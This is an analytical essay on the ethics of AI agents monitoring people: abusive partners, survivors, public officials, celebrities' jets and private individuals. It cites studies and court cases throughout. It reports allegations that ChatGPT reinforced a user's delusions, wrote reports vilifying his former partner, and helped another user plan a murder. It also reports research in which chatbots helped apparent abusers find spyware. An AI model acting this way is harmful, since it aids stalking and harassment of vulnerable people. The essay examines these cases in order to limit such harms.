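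Abuse by partners is common. *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence* (Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues) cites a US estimate that 1 in 4 women and 1 in 10 men have experienced sexual violence, physical violence or stalking by a partner. *Mobile Spyware in Abusive Relationships* (Doerfler) gives 1 in 3 women and 1 in 6 men, probably because it uses a broader definition. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 85% of US domestic violence practitioners in recent studies had worked with clients who experienced abuse through technology. That figure counts practitioners, so it doesn't show how many people have a partner who monitors them.

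Monitoring can become more dangerous after a couple separates. While they live together, an abusive man often knows where his partner is without trying, but once she leaves, he may need to track her to find her. In one account quoted by Chatterjee and colleagues, an abusive partner tracked a woman's phone to a building and kicked in the speaker's front door.

Studies of murdered women suggest that such cases are part of a wider pattern. McFarlane and colleagues (1999) found that partners or former partners had stalked 76% of 141 women in the year before killing them. Campbell and colleagues (2003) compared 220 American women killed by partners with 343 abused women who were still alive. The odds of being killed were about nine times as high for women who had separated from a highly controlling partner after living with him as for women who had not separated and whose partners were less controlling.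 Most men who stalk a former partner do not kill her, and neither study tested whether monitoring itself leads to violence. But an agent that finds a woman's new address could remove one of her few protections.

### Suspicion, worry and "we share everything"

Sellers of spy software have long marketed their products to people who suspect their partners. Doerfler shows an advertisement for the app HelloSpy that promised to help customers "Catch Cheating Spouses". Prakash and colleagues review research that found users of online infidelity forums swapping tools and tactics for monitoring their partners.

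A wife who suspects her husband of having an affair may have a better reason than jealousy to monitor him. If she is right, he may be exposing her to infection or spending their savings on someone else, and he may lie if she asks. Her health and their savings are serious interests, but she can protect them in narrower ways, such as taking a medical test, reading their joint account statements, or leaving without proof.

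Monitoring is also badly suited to ending her doubt, because although one message might prove an affair, no number of innocent reports can rule one out. A standing task she sets up out of suspicion therefore has no natural end.

Worry can justify more monitoring, at least briefly, though a controlling partner can also claim to be worried. If a man has talked about suicide and hasn't come home, his wife may look up his location that night, even if he never agreed to it. The emergency doesn't justify hourly checks for the next year, because once he is safe she can ask him what help he wants. He might agree to an alert if he is out after midnight.

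Couples who "share everything" usually haven't agreed to ongoing monitoring by an agent. A woman who gives her boyfriend a password to pay the gas bill hasn't agreed to let him read her email every night. A joint bank account is a harder case, because the records belong to both of them. He may reasonably ask an agent to warn him when the balance is low, but if he asked for a daily list of what she bought and where, he would be using the same records to supervise her.

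He might add that she is welcome to monitor him in return. This makes the arrangement equal only if each has equally little to fear from the other. If she is afraid of him but he isn't afraid of her, he loses little by sharing his location, while she may lose her only chance to visit a friend or a lawyer unnoticed.

### Agreement under threat

Suppose a man tells his girlfriend that he will send private photographs of her to her parents unless she lets his agent read her messages. She signs in and approves the connection herself. Her agreement shows that she would rather have him read her messages than send the photographs, but it doesn't give him permission.

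An agreement made under the boyfriend's threat doesn't give him permission, because he is threatening to cause the harm himself and has no right to do it. If it did, he could get permission for anything by making a bad enough threat. People do often make valid agreements to avoid something worse. For example, a patient can validly consent to an operation only because she would otherwise die. But the surgeon didn't cause her illness and won't make it worse if she refuses.

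The threat doesn't have to be explicit. After one beating, a woman may offer her partner her password without being asked, hoping to avoid another. Her partner could then truthfully tell an agent that sharing it was her idea.

A threat to leave is different, because a partner is entitled to leave. A husband who has discovered an affair might say he will stay only if his wife shares her location for six months. Her agreement can be valid as long as she can stop sharing at any time. Its validity is much more doubtful if her right to stay in the country depends on the marriage, because she could lose her home and her job along with her husband.

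An agent may be unable to tell whether a woman agreed to monitoring willingly or out of fear, because she enters the same password and clicks the same button either way. If it learns that she is afraid, it should avoid telling her partner that she complained, because he could punish her for it.

### Parental software and partner tracking

Regulators and app stores faced a version of this problem before general-purpose agents existed. In 2018, Chatterjee and colleagues searched the web and app stores for software that could help someone spy on a partner, and found several hundred apps. Dozens were openly spyware, but most were dual-use apps with a legitimate purpose, such as keeping a child safe or finding a stolen phone. *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, 2022) described the same difficulty. An app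 for locating children is easy to find in a store and easy for an abuser to use to track a partner.

Abusers often need no special software. Prakash and colleagues compiled 28 means of abuse from earlier research, including shared cloud storage, shared phone plans, social media and account recovery questions.

Google's Play store rules allow apps for parents to monitor their children and for organisations to manage employees' devices. They ban apps for monitoring a spouse, even if the spouse knows and agrees. Permitted apps must show a persistent notification so that they can't run in secret.

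The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has made a similar distinction. In 2019 it settled its first case against a stalkerware developer, Retina-X, which had marketed apps for monitoring children and employees without ensuring that customers used them for those purposes. The settlement required Retina-X to have buyers of any future monitoring app state in writing that they would use it for a legitimate purpose, such as monitoring their own child. The app also had to display an icon that only a parent could remove, and only from a child's phone. In 2021 the commission went further and banned the company behind SpyFone and its chief executive from the surveillance business.

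A written promise does little to stop a determined liar, who can say that his wife's phone belongs to his daughter. The visible icon is more useful because it alerts the person carrying the phone even if the buyer lied. Google's ban on spouse-monitoring apps is stricter than consent alone would require, since some couples sincerely agree to monitoring. The ban is still reasonable, because the store can't distinguish those couples from ones in which a partner agrees out of fear, especially since couples who sincerely agree can use ordinary location sharing instead.

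These rules depend on how a company designs and markets an app, so they fit general-purpose agents poorly. No one markets a scheduled web search as a way to catch a cheating spouse. But an agent receives the customer's actual request, which an app store does not. If a man asks for a daily list of the men his wife has messaged, the agent can infer his purpose from the request alone.

### Doe v. OpenAI

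A lawsuit that a woman filed in San Francisco in April 2026 shows how a former partner's request can draw an AI system into abuse. The case concerns reports and harassment that a man wrote with ChatGPT. Although it does not involve a standing task, it is relevant to monitoring because ChatGPT had only his side of the story and the woman tried to warn OpenAI.

In her *Complaint* (2026), the woman, who uses the name Jane Doe, describes her former boyfriend as a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. After months of using OpenAI's GPT-4o, he came to believe he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. Doe alleges that ChatGPT encouraged this belief and told him powerful forces were watching him. When she urged him in July 2025 to see a mental health professional, he replied that ChatGPT had scored him as a "level 10 in sanity".

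After Doe ended the relationship, he used ChatGPT to analyse the break-up. She alleges that it produced dozens of clinical-looking reports that portrayed her as the abuser. One report, based entirely on his account, gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. He sent reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. She also alleges that he contacted her former employers, faked emails from her company address and revealed private medical information. Having been her partner presumably helped him know whom to contact and what would hurt her.

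Doe argues that OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In her account, events unfolded as follows:

- **28 August 2025:** OpenAI closed the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and rejected his appeal the same day.
- **29 August:** OpenAI restored the account and apologised to him.
- **By 31 August:** He had emailed OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that gave Doe's full name.
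- **13 November:** Doe told OpenAI that he was stalking her with ChatGPT's help, and asked for a permanent ban. A reply the next day called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.
- **31 December:** He left a voicemail suggesting that she might not walk away "with your legs intact". He then used ChatGPT to encode a message implying that she might be dead, and sent it to her and her family.
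- **January 2026:** He texted her, "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him later that month, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.
- **8 April:** A court that had found him unfit to stand trial ordered his release, because the state had not moved him to a mental health facility in time.

Doe sued the next day. Her claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she wants punitive damages and an order to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. OpenAI replied that it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts.

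In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), she also sought an emergency order keeping the man off all OpenAI products and requiring the company to ensure that he had not opened new accounts. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions* adds that she wanted OpenAI to tell her if he tried to regain access and to preserve his chat logs for trial.

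On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). He also gave the company until 17 April to hand the chat logs to Doe's lawyers. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, which is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November. No later ruling appears to have been reported.

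The order only kept the suspension in place for a few weeks, so it doesn't establish that Doe's allegations are true. When she filed the complaint, she had no direct access to the chat logs and relied on what the man had sent her, his descriptions of his chats, and emails he had copied to her. One screenshot included a chat titled "Fetal suffocation calculation", which she treats as a sign of violent planning. The law professor Eugene Volokh guesses in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the title referred to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women harms the fetus. That seems plausible, since he had given similar titles to other files. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for another chat, titled "Violence list expansion".

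Doe must also prove that ChatGPT contributed to her injuries. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, called the causal link "very attenuated" in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). The man might have harassed her without a chatbot. But Doe argues that ChatGPT let him produce long, official-looking documents faster than he could have alone.

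The order also raises a free speech question. OpenAI argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose could violate the First Amendment, and Volokh shares the concern, partly because the man had no chance to speak at the hearing. The objection applies to court orders, so OpenAI could still have chosen to close the account in November.

Doe notes that OpenAI's policies already prohibited harassment and attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. That wording would cover many standing tasks about a former partner. But Doe could report the man only because he kept sending her what he had made, and a woman whose former boyfriend secretly receives a daily report about her has no such material to forward to the company.

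A company can't simply believe every complaint, either. An abusive man might discover that his former partner has an agent watching for news of him and report her as a stalker.

### The survivor who watches her abuser

A survivor may need to know when the man who abused her leaves custody, moves nearby, breaks a court order or starts threatening her. Official services can provide some of this information. In most US states, people can register with a service called VINE to learn when a prisoner's custody status changes. England and Wales have a contact scheme for victims of certain serious offences. These services are a good first choice because they get custody information from the authorities and reveal little else about the man's life.

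They can't help with a man who has never been charged, or one who has served his sentence and rents a flat two streets away. An agent could fill part of that gap by checking public sources and reporting only changes that affect the survivor's safety, though it may miss him completely.

Alerts about a former partner's release can put the woman who receives them in danger. If he still knows her email password, he could read one and learn that she is watching him. Before starting, the agent should ask her whether anyone else can open her account or see her phone, and it should keep his name out of lock-screen notifications.

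The agent has a further problem, because an abuser could make each of these requests himself.

| Request about a former partner | How a survivor could use the answer | How an abuser could use it |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me if they move" | To avoid the area or change her locks | To find the new home |
| "Tell me if they file anything in court" | To prepare for a custody hearing | To learn that she is seeking protection |
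| "Tell me if they post about me" | To save threats as evidence | To find out whom she has told |
| "Tell me when they get out of custody" | To stay with a friend that week | To be waiting at the gate |

An abuser can also claim to be the victim, and may believe it. Doe says her former boyfriend called their relationship the greatest "relational abuse" he had ever suffered. Another lawsuit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusion that her husband was abusive, then helped her plan his murder. A detailed, heartfelt story is therefore weak evidence that the user is the one in danger.

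Most people who seek help as victims may still be telling the truth. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, extracted questions from ten years of posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. They kept 2,797 questions about abuse through technology that appeared to come from victims and set aside 242 (about 8% of the total) associated with abusive intent. They used a language model to sort the posts, and it would have counted an abuser who convincingly posed as a victim among the victims. The true share of abusers could therefore be higher, and people who approach an agent may differ from those who post on a forum.

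If an agent refused everyone who might be lying, it would turn away many people in danger. But it can limit what a liar gains by giving less precise answers. A survivor can often protect herself if she knows that her abuser has moved to her town, even if she doesn't know his street address. If she needs the address for a court order, the police or the court may be able to help. Less precise answers still carry some risk, since an abuser could ask about one town after another until he gets a yes. The agent should be wary if the user keeps changing the area.

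### Chatbot advice to survivors

A survivor who uses an agent for monitoring will probably ask it for advice as well. Prakash and colleagues tested how well chatbots give such advice. They collected 385 questions about abuse through technology from research papers, Reddit and Quora, and selected 193 that covered a wide range of abuse. They put these to two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends Ruth.

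Two researchers checked the answers against guidance from trusted organisations. They rated GPT-4o on 139 questions from apparent survivors and each of the other systems on 43 of these, for a total of 268 answers. They found a flaw in accuracy, completeness or safety in 86% of the answers, although the paper's introduction gives 81%. GPT-4o had the lowest share of unsafe answers (54%) and Aimee had the highest (74%). The specialised chatbots did no better overall than the general ones.

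Many of the unsafe answers left out a warning. In 88 cases, the chatbot didn't warn the survivor against alerting the abuser while collecting evidence. In 80, it didn't mention that a change, such as removing his access to an account, could make him more violent. Other advice didn't work. All four systems sometimes recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, to people dealing with spyware or harassment, but a VPN doesn't stop spyware already on the phone.

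The researchers also surveyed 114 survivors about whether they could act on the advice. Some found the chatbots' answers "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and some worried that the answers did not account for the risk of escalation.

An answer counted as flawed if it fell short on any of the three measures, so the 86% includes many answers that were partly useful. The models were also old by the end of 2026, and none was a reasoning model. Each could reply only once, whereas a good adviser would first ask whether the survivor still lives with the abuser.

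In a newer study, Tabassum and colleagues collected 250 answers from three general models and two survivor-support chatbots, and found damaging guidance in 19.6% of the answers they checked by hand. The chatbots did somewhat worse than two sources a survivor might otherwise use, web pages from Google searches (17.3%) and Reddit threads (13.3%). Every chatbot sometimes ignored the risk of escalation. The earlier study used different questions and a different definition of unsafe advice, so the lower figure in the newer one doesn't show that chatbots have improved.

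Prakash and colleagues also included questions that seemed to come from abusers, such as one asking which spyware works on a recent iPhone. All four systems gave some answers that could help an abuser, and Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds of these questions. That fraction is rough, because the researchers appear to have checked only six such questions for each of those two chatbots. More troubling, the standard prompt for the general models introduced the user as a victim of partner abuse, even when the question was a request for spyware. The researchers didn't test the same questions without that introduction, so it's unclear whether it made the models more willing to help.

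## Public role as a ground for watching

A survivor monitors one man because of what he did to her, whereas a reporter whose agent monitors a government minister relies on the minister's public role and may never have met the minister. That role can justify monitoring without consent, but only of part of the minister's life. A public role justifies less monitoring of people who are famous but hold no power.

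### Degrees of public status

| Who | Example | What strangers may follow | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-holder | A minister | Decisions, spending, declared interests, public statements | Home, family life, most health matters |
| Person who sought fame | A singer | Releases, concerts, interviews, paid endorsements | Hotels, friendships, medical care |
| Person drawn into one event | A passer-by who filmed a fatal arrest | Their part in the event, while people still dispute it | The rest of their life |
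| Relative of any of these | A minister's teenage son | Benefits that come from the role, such as a government job | Almost everything else |

These categories overlap, and a person's title may not show how public their role is. The head of a large company may affect more lives than a junior minister. A town councillor may be unknown ten miles away, but local taxpayers still have a claim to know how she votes.

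Public status can also fade. The passer-by may have returned to ordinary life within a year, so a standing task to monitor him should have an end date.

### Power and the claim to know

The main argument for watching office-holders starts from the power they have over other people.

1. A minister can help or harm many people by using the powers of the office.
2. Those people can prevent or correct misuse only if they can find out how the minister uses those powers.
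3. So they have a claim to know how the minister uses them.

The conclusion covers only the use of power, so it does not entitle anyone to know where the minister's daughter goes to school. The argument also applies to a company director or a billionaire donor, to the extent of their power.

However, this limit is hard to maintain because private conduct can affect public work. A minister who drinks heavily may decide badly in a crisis, and one who is sleeping with a lobbyist may favour the lobbyist's clients. A reporter could therefore claim to need every private fact, since any of them might matter.

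The limit holds if the reporter has to state the connection to the minister's public role before looking. Evidence of an affair with a lobbyist is a reason to examine their meetings and the contracts that followed. It would be wrong to have an agent log the minister's evenings in case something turns up. This rule will leave some scandals undiscovered, but without it, anyone who took office would give up their whole private life, and much of their family's.

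A singer rarely has this kind of power. Because she influences people, the public may have a claim to know whether a company paid her to praise its product. Otherwise, the main justification for following her is her own invitation, which covers the tour dates she announces but not the hotel she keeps secret.

### The European test

Princess Caroline of Monaco spent more than ten years in the German courts trying to stop magazines from printing photographs of her shopping, riding, skiing and eating out. The courts held that someone so prominent had to tolerate such pictures unless she had withdrawn to a secluded place. In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this rule gave her too little protection and violated her right to respect for private life.

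The court's decisive test was whether the pictures contributed to "a debate of general interest". It found that they did not, because she held no official function and the pictures showed only her private life. The court added that the public has no legitimate interest in knowing where she is, even when she is somewhere others can see her. This reasoning nearly rules out letting a fan track which hotels a singer stays in.

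All the judges agreed on the result, but Ireneu Cabral Barreto thought the majority had defined public interest too narrowly. He considered Caroline a public figure and would have allowed the pictures of her shopping, though not those of her riding or playing tennis.

In 2012, in a second case, brought by Caroline and her husband, the European Court of Human Rights called them public figures whether or not she had official functions. It allowed a photograph from their skiing holiday to be published because the article discussed how the family behaved during the illness of her father, the reigning prince. The German courts had banned two similar photographs that served only to entertain. The court therefore considered what each picture added, as well as the couple's status as public figures.

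On the same day, the court ruled for the publisher Axel Springer, whose newspaper had reported a television actor's arrest for cocaine possession at Munich's beer festival. The actor was famous for playing a police superintendent, and he had discussed his private life in interviews. Together, the two judgments set out these criteria:

- whether the report contributes to a debate of general interest
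- how well known the person is, and what the report is about
- how the person has behaved towards the press before
- how the publisher got the information, and whether it is true
- the content, form and consequences of the publication
- how severely the national courts punished the publisher

Most of these also apply to monitoring. The court accepts that sport and the performing arts can be of general interest, but has ruled that a president's rumoured marital troubles and a famous singer's money problems were not. It also holds that past cooperation with the press can reduce a person's protection but never remove it. Koltay, a legal scholar, likewise concludes from the court's cases that a public figure's privacy narrows where their private life touches public affairs, but does not disappear.

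These cases concern publication, whereas an agent may report to a single reader. That difference weakens the fan's justification for monitoring more than the reporter's, because the reporter's notes may lead to an article, while the fan's private list of hotels doesn't contribute to public debate.

### The American test

The best-known American distinction between public and private people comes from defamation law, the law on false statements that damage a reputation. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a Chicago lawyer sued a magazine that had falsely linked him to communism. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's rules, public officials and public figures can win damages only by proving that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, while private people can win by proving less.

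The court recognised two main kinds of public figure. A few people are so famous or powerful that they are public figures for all purposes. More often, someone joins a particular controversy, or gets drawn into one, and becomes a public figure only for the issues it raises. Gertz had written books and served on local committees, but none of the prospective jurors had heard of him, and the court treated him as a private person.

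Gossip alone doesn't make someone a public figure. In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976, reproduced on FindLaw), a magazine argued that a much-discussed divorce was a public controversy. The court held that a dispute isn't a public controversy just because it interests the public.

The idea that a person can be public on only one issue suits standing tasks well, because an agent can be limited to that issue. For example, if a passer-by filmed an arrest, an agent could follow what he says about it and ignore his new job and his wedding.

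The court's reasons for the distinction apply less well to monitoring. The first reason was that public figures can usually reach an audience to answer a lie. But if an agent correctly reports which hotel a singer is in, she has nothing to correct, and a public statement would only draw more people there. The second was that people who seek office or prominence accept a greater risk of damaging falsehoods. They may accept unfair criticism as part of the job without accepting strangers outside their bedrooms.

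### The reporter and the fan

Suppose a reporter's agent follows a minister's votes, declared interests and public statements. All of these are part of the minister's public role, and official registers exist so that people can check them. Combining the records is a benefit here, though it counted against the man who copied a woman's running log. A vote, a shareholding and a speech may each look unremarkable, but together they could show that the minister helped a company she partly owns.

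A fan's agent that tracks a singer's hotels finds out where she sleeps, which she tries to hide and has nothing to do with her music. The fan may only want to wave from the pavement, but if he posts the hotel's name in a group chat with 400 members, he can't control what the others do with it.

What the agent collects and how soon it reports it matter more than whether the watcher is a reporter or a fan. A reporter may ask what a minister's hotel cost taxpayers last month, but has no similar claim to know where the minister is staying tonight. A fan may ask for an alert whenever a singer endorses a product.

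### Threats to officials and stalking of celebrities

Public figures face danger from a few of the people who follow them. The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, investigated 14,938 worrying statements and acts aimed at members, their families and their staff in 2025, up from 9,474 in 2024. Most cases never lead to violence, and some of the rise may come from better reporting. James and colleagues (2016) surveyed British members of parliament, and 18% of the 239 who replied said they had experienced an attack or an attempted attack. Members with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

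Some attackers have relied on information that could be obtained lawfully. In 1989, an obsessed fan killed the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her front door after a private investigator got her address from California's motor vehicle records. In June 2025, a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at home. Investigators said the man charged had notebooks listing politicians' names and websites for finding people's addresses. Relatives can be victims even when they aren't the target. In 2020, a lawyer who had gathered personal details about the federal judge Esther Salas went to her house and killed her son.

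An agent can't sort safe fans from dangerous ones by how warmly they write. Dietz and colleagues (1991) studied letters that 214 people had sent to Hollywood celebrities, and found that those who made threats were no more likely to try to approach the celebrity than those who didn't.

### Tracking private jets

Aircraft in the United States must generally broadcast their position to avoid collisions, and anyone with a suitable antenna can receive the signal. The Intercept's *How to Track Kash Patel's Jet* (2025) explains that thousands of volunteers pool the signals they receive on a free website, ADS-B Exchange, which shows planes even if their owners have asked to be left out.

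Jack Sweeney, a Florida student, used such data to run accounts that posted the movements of celebrities' jets. One that tracked Elon Musk's jet had more than 530,000 followers at its peak (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Taylor Swift's lawyers threaten legal action against the 21-year-old*, 2024). In December 2023, Taylor Swift's lawyers told him to stop, saying his posts gave stalkers a "roadmap to carry out their plans" (Charalambous and Osteen, *Jet-tracking account gave Taylor Swift's stalkers a 'roadmap'*, 2024). Sweeney's lawyers replied that the demand had no legal basis (FOX 35, *UCF student to Taylor Swift*).

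Both sides could be right, because lawful information can still be dangerous. A stalker who sees a post that a jet has just landed knows which airport to go to and when. There is little direct evidence that this has happened. The Fader's *Taylor Swift sends cease-and-desist to student behind private jet tracker* (2024) mentions a man charged with stalking after his arrest near Swift's New York home, but that address was already well known, so he had little need for flight data. Still, stalkers have little reason to explain how they found someone, so some cases may be unknown, and the Schaeffer killing shows that a single address can help a stalker find and kill someone.

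Researchers and journalists have used flight data to estimate Swift's carbon emissions, follow Russian oligarchs and map the CIA's secret torture programme, so her lawyers went too far in claiming that nobody had a legitimate interest in the flights. But these uses need different amounts of detail.

| Purpose | Detail that is enough |
|---|---|
| Estimating a singer's emissions | Total flying time for the year |
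| Checking whether an official took a holiday at public expense | Date, route and cost, after the trip |
| Meeting the passenger at the airport | Live position |

Sweeney later began posting with a 24-hour delay. That prevents an ambush on landing, but it still reveals where the passenger is if they stay for a week. The delay also doesn't hide patterns, so a stalker could predict a regular Friday flight as easily as the runner's Tuesdays. Publishing less detail, such as a monthly total or a region instead of an airport, deals with this better.

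Neither measure stops people from reading the live broadcasts themselves. Sweeney has defended his accounts by saying that he only repeats public information. But an account or agent that sends an alert for every landing saves a stalker work that might have deterred them.

Meta removed Sweeney's accounts from Instagram and Threads in October 2024, citing "the risk of physical harm to individuals". According to Fortune (2024), these included accounts tracking the jets of Donald Trump and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis. Gizmodo reports that the ban also covered trackers of Russian oligarchs' planes. A rule requiring delayed and less detailed posts would have protected Swift without hiding how politicians travel.

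US regulators have instead made it harder to connect a plane with its owner. Since March 2025, private owners have been able to ask the Federal Aviation Administration to keep their names and addresses off its websites (FAA, 2025). In July 2026, four aviation groups asked for tighter limits, according to AVweb's *Pilot Groups Press FAA On Aircraft Registry Data*. In a letter published by AOPA (2026), an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the groups argue that people can combine the registry with other databases to identify owners, which puts the owners at risk. They are right about the danger of combining databases, but hiding owners' names protects a businessman who lends his jet to a politician as well as a singer with a stalker.

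### The FBI director's flights

Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, objected on safety grounds to the tracking of his flights. In October 2025, plane trackers followed a Justice Department jet to an airport near a Pennsylvania arena where his girlfriend, the singer Alexis Wilkins, had performed. The jet then flew to Nashville, where she lives. Patel called the use of such data "cowardly" and said it "jeopardizes our safety". In 2023, before he became director, he used the same kind of data to criticise his predecessor's flights.

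The case for accountability is strong. For security reasons, FBI directors must use government aircraft even for personal trips, but they must repay the cost of those trips. The FBI did not answer when The Intercept asked whether Patel had done so. Two Democratic members of Congress, Raskin and Kamlager-Dove (2025), credited public flight logs and Wilkins's posts with exposing Patel's use of the jet. The posts mattered because flight data alone does not show who is on board or why.

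Garcia and Hassan (2026) asked Congress's audit office to review officials' travel, citing reports of more than ten trips by Patel that probably broke the rules. Raskin and Durbin (2026) demanded the route and cost of every flight Patel took on FBI aircraft, and whether it was personal or official. These accusations come from political opponents, but Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, had already asked for the same information.

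Patel's safety argument also has some merit, since the head of the FBI has dangerous enemies. Steffan Watkins, a researcher who tracks government flights, told The Intercept that China, Russia and Iran already have better ways to follow such planes. That answers the worry about foreign spies, but a lone gunman could still use a free flight-tracking website.

Delaying the reports resolves most of the conflict, because Congress asked only about past flights. An agent could send a reporter a weekly list of the jet's completed trips without reporting where Patel is now. A reporter might occasionally need live data to photograph who gets off the plane, but that would only require tracking one planned trip, with an editor's approval, rather than a standing task.

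The official shouldn't control the delay, or he could use it to hide misuse as well as his location. After the October trip, a jet-watcher named Seraphin said that Patel had blocked access to the plane's tracking data and that he himself had paid extra to keep following it, according to The Daily Beast.

Wilkins is a more delicate case. Her posts about an event that Patel flew to on a government jet are relevant to his conduct, but an agent that studied everything she posted in case he appeared would be monitoring her because of something he might have done.

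### Police and immigration officers

Disputes over US immigration officers in 2025 and 2026 concerned people with much less authority than Patel. ICEBlock, an iPhone app, let users report nearby sightings of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers without naming them. Apple removed it in October 2025 after the Justice Department said the app endangered officers. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, compared it to apps that warn drivers about speed traps.

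A website called ICE List published officers' names. Its founder, Dominick Skinner, told Politico in 2025 that volunteers used AI to reconstruct masked officers' faces and then searched for matching photographs. In September 2025, federal prosecutors charged three women in Los Angeles, alleging that they had followed an ICE officer home from work, livestreamed the pursuit and posted his address.

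Even a junior officer can detain people and use force, and someone who suffers abuse may need the officer's name to complain or sue. If officers wear masks and show no identification, outsiders may be the only people willing to identify them. But officers and their families can face harassment or worse once strangers know where they live.

The size of the danger is disputed. The Department of Homeland Security said that assaults on ICE officers had risen by more than 1,000%. Colorado Public Radio checked court records in 2025 and found that charges for assaulting federal officers had risen by about 25%. Charges exclude assaults that prosecutors never pursue, so the true increase could be larger, but the gap is too wide to accept the department's figure without question. Neither figure measures how often people tracked officers to their homes.

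An officer's name and conduct on duty are part of the public role, but their home address, route to work and children's school are not. An agent could reasonably follow lawsuits, complaints and court rulings about a named officer. It should not identify an officer from an image in which software has filled in the hidden half of the face, because the result is partly guesswork and an ongoing monitoring task could then report on the wrong person every day.

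### Who counts as a journalist

Many of the people who track government planes are hobbyists. One of them, software engineer John Wiseman, told The Intercept that the public might never have learned about aerial surveillance of protests without "a bunch of nerds obsessed with planes". A rule that allowed only professional reporters to monitor officials would have excluded these hobbyists. But a rule that treated anyone who publishes as a journalist would also cover a stalker who started a newsletter about his former girlfriend.

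Whether someone is doing journalism is better judged by their work than by whether they are paid for it. In the Axel Springer case, the European Court of Human Rights tied journalists' protection to good faith, an accurate factual basis and the ethics of the profession. By that standard, a hobbyist who checks flight records, asks the official involved for comment and corrects mistakes is doing journalism, while a paid photographer who waits outside a singer's hotel may not be.

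A user can easily claim to be a reporter, and an agent can observe little that would confirm it. But the agent often doesn't need to know whether the claim is true. For example, a retired teacher has as much right to a minister's voting record as a newspaper does, so the agent can give it to either.

The user's profession matters more when a request goes beyond the person's public role, such as a request to monitor a minister's private meetings. A genuine reporter may have evidence that connects those meetings to a government contract, and an editor who will decide what to print. But even with a press card, a reporter who can't explain how the meetings relate to the minister's work has no better claim to monitor them than the fan has to track the singer's hotels.

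## Purpose and method in investigating private people

A private person has no public role that could justify monitoring without consent, so an investigator has to rely on a purpose. Almost any watcher can name one; even a stalker can say he only wants the truth. A purpose helps justify monitoring only if it is specific enough to determine which facts the investigator needs and when to stop looking.

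Suppose an insurer pays a man a monthly benefit because he says an injury prevents him from lifting, and then hears that he is working for a removals firm. "Is he doing paid lifting work?" is a much better question for an investigator's agent than "Is he honest?", because everything in his life might bear on his honesty. The narrower question justifies checking the firm's public pages and his own advertisements, but not his friendships.

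The monitoring should end when the investigator finds clear evidence of such work, or after an agreed period, such as six weeks, if there is none. Without that limit, an innocent man would be monitored indefinitely.

### What should end the monitoring

| Purpose | Question | What ends the monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected insurance fraud | Is he doing work he says he can't do? | Clear evidence, or an agreed date |
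| Tracing assets | What does she own that could pay a court judgment? | Payment, or a list of assets that covers the debt |
| Human rights investigation | Did this soldier take part in a killing? | The case closes, or evidence clears him |
| Business partnership | Has he told the truth about his companies and debts? | The deal is signed or abandoned |
| First date | Is he who he says he is, and does he have a record of violence? | One check before they meet |
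| Employment | Does she still hold the licence her job requires? | She leaves the job |
| Tenancy | Can she afford the rent? | The lease is signed |

Secrecy is easiest to justify in asset tracing and human rights investigations. A debtor who learns that a creditor is looking for her savings can move them, and a suspected soldier can delete an incriminating video. Human rights investigations may also last for years, because courts act slowly and some witnesses speak only after a government falls. The investigator should still review periodically whether the soldier remains a suspect.

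A single check is usually enough for a business partner or a date. A businesswoman might reasonably want an alert if her partner's company becomes insolvent after they sign a contract, and she can write that into the contract. After a good first date, a woman can ask the man about himself. If her agent keeps sending her daily reports on him, she is monitoring a partner, and her original purpose for checking him no longer covers the reports.

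Employers have a better case for repeated checks, because an employee's fitness for a job can change. In England and Wales, people who work with children can join a service that lets an employer check, with the worker's permission, whether their criminal record certificate is still current. The check doesn't reveal what has changed. An agent that read a teacher's social media every day would reveal far more and be a worse guide to whether children were safe with her.

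Employers may sometimes monitor workers secretly, but only for a short time. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), a supermarket had secretly filmed its tills after large unexplained losses. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the cashiers' privacy rights, partly because the filming lasted only ten days and stopped once the manager had identified the thieves.

A landlord has less need to check on a tenant repeatedly, because once she has moved in, he can see from his bank account whether she is paying the rent.

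### How professional investigators limit themselves

A good reason for investigating someone doesn't justify every method. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for people who use public information to investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. Under its data minimisation rule, investigators should collect information only if they can state a purpose that justifies it, the information is necessary for that purpose, and the collection is proportionate.

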